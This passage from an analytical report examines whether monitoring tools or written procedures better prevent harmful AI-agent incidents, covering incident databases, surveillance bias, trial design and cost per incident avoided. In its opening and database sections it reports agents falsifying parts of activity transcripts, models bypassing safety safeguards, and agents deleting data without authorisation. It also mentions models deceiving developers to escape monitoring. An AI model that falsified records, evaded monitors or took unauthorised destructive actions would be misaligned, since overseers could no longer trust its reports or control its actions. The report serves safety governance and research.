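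Banks have concentrated on limiting what agents can do. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (23 November 2026), which relies on unnamed banking and industry sources, reports that banks are separating agents from critical systems, restricting their credentials, and keeping passwords and activity records out of their reach. Protecting activity records matters because a monitor that reads a false record may not detect a problem. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined, though only on a small scale.

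One source told Reuters that the Hugging Face attack showed written instructions alone may not prevent unwanted actions. The conclusion is sensible, but the attack is weak evidence for it because OpenAI had left out the instructions that greatly reduced the behaviour in its later test. The UK institute's list of forbidden systems and the October cases are better evidence.

Reuters reported that no bank had suffered such an incident, so the new controls are precautions and nobody yet knows whether they work. The controls also need procedures, because shutting down an agent could interrupt loan processing or fraud detection. Banks are testing backup arrangements for both, without which a manager might hesitate to use a kill switch.

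## Whether incident counts can settle the comparison

The eight cases became public for reasons that had little to do with which safeguards work. Several organisations keep larger, more systematic public databases, which list thousands of incidents but contain very little about how much each company used AI or which safeguards it was running. A researcher would need that information, as well as the number of incidents at each company, to compare instruments with written procedures.

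### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects reports of alleged harms and near harms involving AI systems. People submit the reports, mostly news articles, and human editors check them. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes 148 additions between May and July 2026, compared with 108 in the three months to January. The additions took the database's numbering to 1,618.

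That is a 37 per cent increase in entries, but not necessarily in harm. Reports of faked election videos in Kosovo prompted Atherton to search the local press for earlier cases, and he added a cluster of them. One scam in the same batch dates from January 2020. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

Most entries also have little to do with the booking company's choice. Only 11 of the 148 are in the group that covers AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Another 27 are scams and impersonations, which neither a monitor on the company's agent nor a usage policy for its staff would prevent.

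The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, takes a more automated approach. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses AI models to sort news coverage into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could. In November 2026 it listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards. In one entry, Anthropic's Claude accidentally deleted a law professor's lecture notes, which he got back. This is much like the incidents the booking company worries about. Another entry is a forecast that AI may cost Germany 800,000 jobs over 15 years.

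Even the total is unstable. According to the OECD, the website showed about 17,629 entries when the newest event was dated 14 September, and about 17,048 when the newest was dated 16 September. Perhaps someone had merged duplicates or changed the filter, but a researcher who didn't know this might mistake the drop of about 581 entries for a change in the number of incidents.

The cybersecurity company Manifold Security keeps the ledger that comes closest to covering the incidents that matter here. It lists publicly reported cases in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the ledger had 59 such cases by 30 October 2026.

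| Database | What it counts | Latest total |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Alleged harms and near harms involving AI, from submitted reports | Numbered up to 1,618 at the end of July 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards that software finds in the news | About 18,935 in November 2026 |
| Manifold ledger | Harmful agent actions that the operator did not intend | 59 at the end of October 2026 |

A fourth list, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, has more than 7,000 entries. Totals vary so much between lists that people can cite one to argue that AI incidents are rare or another to argue that they are common.

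### Growing use

Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, wrote that AI's potential to cause harm had become clearer, and cited AIID figures showing that incident reports rose 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024. He may be right, but people also used AI far more over those years, and journalists wrote about it more.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that a raw incident count combines: how readily people report incidents, how much they use AI, and how often each use causes harm. The paper tests this approach on conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and estimates how often the chatbot encouraged the thoughts or behavior, or failed to discourage them.

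| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Separate cases of individual harm among those entries | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations of this kind | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

The number of entries rose almost tenfold, mostly because the monitor lists general articles about the problem and often lists the same event more than once. It groups articles only if they appear within four days of each other, but coverage of a death can continue for years. The estimated number of bad conversations rose by about two-thirds, but the share of conversations that went badly fell by almost half. Depending on which figure they used, someone could argue that chatbots were becoming much more dangerous, somewhat more harmful overall, or safer to use.

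The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures about ChatGPT to every other chatbot, including companion apps popular with teenagers. Mengesha and colleagues put the probability that use rose while the harm per conversation fell at only 59 per cent. They could not classify the trend in either cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose how often they try.

For AI agents, the necessary usage figures are mostly missing. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, another vendor's list, states that it does not provide deployment base rates (how many agents are in use). Without them, nobody can turn 59 incidents into a rate. If companies had deployed 59,000 agents for a year, the rate would be 1 per 1,000 deployment-years. If they had deployed 5.9 million, it would be 1 per 100,000.

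### Different definitions

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the definitions that databases and laws use. AIID includes events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD counts an event only if it led to harm. The EU AI Act covers "serious" incidents, such as a death or serious damage to property. California's SB 53 mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk, but it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The PocketOS deletion would qualify for AIID and probably for the OECD monitor, but not under the California law, since nobody was hurt.

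They also point out that nobody has settled how to count repeated incidents. Suppose a fault would make the booking company's agent delete current reservations 50 times, but a monitor lets staff notice and stop it after three. The monitor prevented 47 incidents if the company counts each deletion, but appears to have prevented none if it counts each fault, since there was one fault either way. A checklist that prevented the fault would reduce the count under both rules.

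Near misses could help because they are more common than incidents. But Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for recording near misses in AI, unlike in more mature high-risk industries.

### Late and incomplete disclosure

In Manifold's ledger, the median time between an agent's first harmful action and the company's disclosure was 70 days. This means that only about half of the incidents that began on 21 August, and that companies would eventually disclose, were public by 30 October. A researcher who compared the autumn with the spring would count fewer incidents in the autumn even if the actual number had not changed. The true delay is probably longer, because the median leaves out incidents that companies have yet to disclose.

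Waiting can make sense when a weakness needs to be fixed before attackers learn of it. But one executive told IT Brew that a 70-day wait is effectively as long as two years.

An outsider would also struggle to tell from a typical disclosure whether a monitor was running or a rule existed, which is the information this comparison most needs. Only 24 per cent of the incidents (about 14) came with a full account of the root cause, and only 12 per cent (about 7) with the exact model and version. Manifold sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the problem.

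Mandatory reporting has not filled the gap in incident data. Mengesha and colleagues explain that reports under the EU AI Act go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. The laws in California and New York cover only a few developers and the most serious events, and they do not require public disclosure either. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction had required or encouraged reporting of AI incidents specifically.

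Industry may collect better incident data sooner. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a plan by more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Members would have to disclose certain agent incidents and keep detailed records of what went wrong, which could provide much better accounts of causes. However, the exchange would not produce incident rates unless members also reported how many agents they run.

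### Surveillance bias

Better reporting also creates *surveillance bias*, a rise in recorded incidents that comes from looking harder for them rather than from more harm. Hospitals encountered this problem some years ago.

After surgery, a clot can form in a vein and travel to the lungs. Hospitals try to prevent this with drugs or compression devices, and US regulators have used clot rates to measure hospital quality. In *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure*, Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013) checked whether the measure works. HealthDay reports that they used Medicare claims for 954,926 surgical patients at 2,786 hospitals.

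Hospitals with higher quality scores gave preventive treatment more often but had higher clot rates, even after adjustment for how ill their patients were, probably because they scanned more patients. MDedge reports that hospitals that did the fewest scans diagnosed 5.0 clots per 1,000 discharges, while those that did the most diagnosed 13.5. Patients who chose a hospital by its clot rate might therefore have avoided the most careful ones.

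Some of the relationship could run from clots to scans, since doctors order scans when they suspect a clot. But this would not easily explain why hospitals that did more to prevent clots appeared to have more of them. Chung, Ju and colleagues (2015) note in *Postoperative Venous Thromboembolism Outcomes Measure* that several studies have found surveillance bias in the same measure.

An AI monitor is a prevention tool and a scanner at once, so it is especially exposed to this bias. The number of incidents a company records is:

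**recorded incidents = true incidents × share detected**

Suppose a group of companies has 100 incidents a year and detects 30 per cent of them. They install monitors, which prevent 40 incidents and detect 80 per cent of the rest.

| | True incidents | Share detected | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| After installing monitors | 60 | 80% | 48 |
| After a strict new rule instead | 90 | 20% | 18 |

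Although the monitors cut incidents by 40 per cent, the number recorded rose by 60 per cent. The recorded number would have fallen only if the monitors had prevented more than 62 of the 100 incidents.

The last row shows the opposite case, in which the companies introduce a rule to discipline anyone whose agent causes an incident. The rule makes staff slightly more careful and much less willing to report, so a 10 per cent improvement looks like a 40 per cent one. A manager who compared the two records would scrap the monitors and keep the rule. Dekker and Pitzer warn that injury targets encourage people to hide injuries, which suggests that this worry is realistic.

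Mengesha and colleagues point out that a constant bias does little damage. A database that captures 5 per cent of incidents every year still shows whether incidents are rising or falling. This is a fair defence of using imperfect data to follow an industry over time, but it doesn't apply to comparing monitoring tools with written procedures, because installing a monitor changes the share of incidents detected.

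A company could try to correct for the bias by estimating how many incidents it misses, for example by comparing two independent sources. If the monitor finds 48 incidents, staff and customers report 15, and 12 appear on both lists, then the monitor caught 80 per cent of the incidents that people reported. If it also caught 80 per cent of all incidents, there were about 60 in total. Monitors and people seem to find different things. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. But the estimate is too low if both sources tend to catch the same obvious incidents, and neither source can reveal a type of incident that nobody notices.

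### Surveys of company practice

Another approach is to survey companies about what safeguards they have and how many incidents they had. These surveys often find that companies with better governance have fewer incidents, as the insurance data on cybersecurity did. This correlation can be large even when the governance does nothing to prevent incidents.

Suppose a survey covers 100 careful companies and 100 careless ones. Each year, 5 per cent of the careful companies and 20 per cent of the careless ones have an incident. Having a written AI policy has no effect on either group, but 80 of the careful companies have a policy, compared with 20 of the careless ones.

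| | Careful companies with an incident | Careless companies with an incident | Share with an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 companies with a policy | 4 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 8% |
| 100 companies without one | 1 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 17% |

A survey could find that companies with a written policy were less than half as likely to have an incident, even if the difference came from how careful the companies were rather than from the policy. The same could be true of monitoring tools. An incident can also come first and lead a company to write its first policy. Adjusting for company size and industry would help, but carefulness is hard to measure with a questionnaire.

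### The missing study

To settle the comparison, a study would have to assign safeguards to companies at random, or nearly so. It would need four groups of companies: one that adds a written procedure, one that adds an instrument, one that adds both, and one that adds neither. Few companies would agree to give an agent live data with no protection, so in practice the last group would keep whatever safeguards it already had.

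The four arms would distinguish the three positions, which predict different results. The figures below are invented incident rates per 1,000 deployment-years.

| If this position is right | Neither | Procedure | Instrument | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments first | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Procedures first | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Only the two together | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

Researchers would have to define the safeguards narrowly and treat a program that blocks deletions and a monitor that sends alerts as different tools.

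They would also have to count incidents without relying on the monitor they are testing. For the booking company, an outside team could compare the live database with a sealed backup each month, look for unexplained changes, and review customer complaints. The team would do the same for every company, without knowing which arm the company was in. This method would work well for deletions, less well for leaks, and badly for a model that gives customers slightly wrong advice.

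Researchers could assign the safeguards in several ways.

| Design | How companies get the safeguard | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | A lottery assigns each company to one arm for the whole study | Carefulness and other differences balance out on average | Companies may refuse, or add safeguards of their own |
| Stepped-wedge rollout | Every company gets the safeguard, in random order | Nobody goes without for good | AI models change during the rollout |
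| Natural experiment | A law or supplier changes the safeguards for some companies and not others | Large and cheap | The two groups may differ, and reporting may change too |

The stepped-wedge design, which Haugen and colleagues used to study the surgical checklist in Norway, suits this question fairly well. Half the companies could adopt the procedure first and half the instrument, and each would add the other safeguard later. Every company would then go through three of the four arms. But most of the data with both safeguards would come from the end of the study, when the companies might be using a better model. Researchers can adjust for the date because companies at different stages use the same models in any given month. The adjustment works only if a new model affects all the companies similarly.

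In a natural experiment, researchers compare how much each group changes. Suppose a supplier turns on automatic review for some customers in August and for the rest in December. Between July and November, harmful sessions fall from 10 to 6 per 100,000 in the early group and from 10 to 8 in the late group. Researchers would credit the review with a reduction of two per 100,000, not four, because the late group's rate fell by two without it.

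Comparing incident counts before and after a new law may not show whether the law reduced incidents, because it can also change how many are reported. The Australian government plans an AI regulator that will enforce strict standards and require rapid incident reporting, according to an entry in the OECD monitor. Recorded incidents in Australia could therefore rise even as the actual number fell.

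### How large the study would have to be

Serious incidents are rare, so any of these designs needs a lot of data. Suppose companies have 2 incidents per 1,000 deployment-years without a safeguard, and that the safeguard halves this to 1. A standard approximation gives the amount of data needed in each arm:

**deployment-years per arm = 7.85 × (old rate + new rate) ÷ (old rate − new rate)²**

The 7.85 depends on how sure the researchers want to be. This value gives them an 80 per cent chance of detecting the halving if it is real (the study's *power*) and a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference if there is none. With rates of 0.002 and 0.001 incidents per deployment-year, each arm needs about 23,500 deployment-years. The researchers would expect about 47 incidents in one arm and 23 or 24 in the other.

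Four arms of this size come to about 94,000 deployment-years. A trial could reach that total by following 94,000 deployments for one year or about 31,000 for three years, but after three years the agents would be several generations out of date.

| What the researchers compare | Rates | Data needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents, with and without a safeguard | 2 and 1 per 1,000 deployment-years | 23,500 deployment-years |
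| Incidents, with a procedure and with an instrument | 1.5 and 1 per 1,000 deployment-years | 78,500 deployment-years |
| Near misses, with and without a safeguard | 200 and 100 per 1,000 deployment-years | 235 deployment-years |
| Harmful agent runs, with and without a safeguard | 100 and 50 per million runs | 471,000 runs |

The comparison that matters here, between a procedure and an instrument, needs more than three times as much data as the test in the first row, because researchers must detect a difference of 0.5 per 1,000 instead of 1.

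Deployments in the same company also tend to go well or badly together, because they share staff and managers. Researchers would have to assign whole companies to each arm, because otherwise people would hear about the procedure from colleagues. They would then have to multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of deployments per company and *r* measures how alike deployments in the same company are, from 0 to 1. With 20 deployments per company and an *r* of 0.05, each arm would need nearly twice as much data.

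This calculation assumes an incident rate of 2 per 1,000. If the true rate were 20 per 1,000, the study would need only a tenth of the data. Until companies publish figures on use, researchers would need a pilot study to find out how large the main study should be.

If near misses are 100 times as common as incidents, a study that counted them would need only 235 deployment-years per arm, which a single industry group could organise. But near misses are a weaker proxy for harm than incidents are, because a safeguard can reduce them without reducing harm, much as oximetry reduced low blood oxygen but not complications. Surveillance bias is also worse for near misses, because a harmless event may go unrecorded unless someone was watching.

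A company with a million agent runs a year could fill four study arms in about two years by counting runs, but the runs aren't independent. One misleading instruction could produce 50 harmful runs in an afternoon, and the formula would count them as 50 separate pieces of evidence. Someone also has to find the harmful runs among hundreds of thousands of harmless ones without using the monitor.

### Cost per incident avoided

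The original question was about money, so counting incidents is only half of it. The usual measure would be:

**cost per incident avoided = extra cost of the safeguard ÷ (incidents without it − incidents with it)**

The comparison has to include the resources and disruption involved in running each safeguard, as well as its purchase price. A monitor uses computing power and staff time for handling alerts, and it interrupts legitimate work. A procedure requires training, updates, and time from the people who follow it.

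Suppose 100 companies together expect 50 incidents a year. In the first comparison below, each spends £20,000 on one kind of safeguard. In the second, each buys either a typical procedure for £5,000 or a typical instrument for £80,000.

| | Total cost | Incidents avoided | Cost per incident avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure, equal budget | £2 million | 10 | £200,000 |
| Instrument, equal budget | £2 million | 20 | £100,000 |
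| Procedure, typical price | £500,000 | 8 | £62,500 |
| Instrument, typical price | £8 million | 25 | £320,000 |

The instrument gives twice the value for money when budgets are equal, but the procedure gives five times the value at typical prices. Both results can be true because the first few thousand pounds spent on either safeguard usually achieve more than the next few thousand. In this example, quadrupling the spending on procedures prevents only two more incidents. A trial that compared a cheap checklist with an expensive monitor would therefore not show which safeguard a company should spend £20,000 on.

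Equal budgets matter most for the arm that gets both safeguards. If each safeguard costs £20,000, that arm costs £40,000 and may do best simply because it has twice the money. Splitting £20,000 between the two makes the comparison fair for a company with a fixed budget, but it weakens each safeguard, so the result no longer shows whether the full versions reinforce each other. A thorough study would need a fifth arm to test the combination at both £20,000 and £40,000.

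Because incidents differ in severity, researchers could add up the value in pounds of the losses avoided instead of counting incidents, but one huge loss might then determine the result.

Estimates of the cost per incident avoided would be imprecise even with 23,500 deployment-years in each arm. Suppose the safeguard costs £100 per deployment-year, or £2.35 million in total, and the researchers observe the halving in incidents they expected. The best estimate is £100,000 per incident avoided. But because of chance, the true number avoided could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 40, which puts the true cost per incident between about £59,000 and £334,000. A study of this size could distinguish between two safeguards only if their value for money differed enormously.

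Some sources report the resources used for individual safeguards, such as the four person-months that outside reviewers spent on Google DeepMind's safety case, or the extra computing for Anthropic's classifiers. But they don't link those figures to incidents during deployment. The OECD monitor's entries list the industry, the type of harm and how autonomous the system was, but not which safeguards were in place or what resources they required.

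Companies could supply such figures, though they would first have to agree on what belongs in each budget. An engineer at the booking company might spend a week deciding which deletions the agent may make, then use the list to write both a page of the staff handbook and the settings for a monitor. Charging the whole week to either one would make the other look cheaper than it is.
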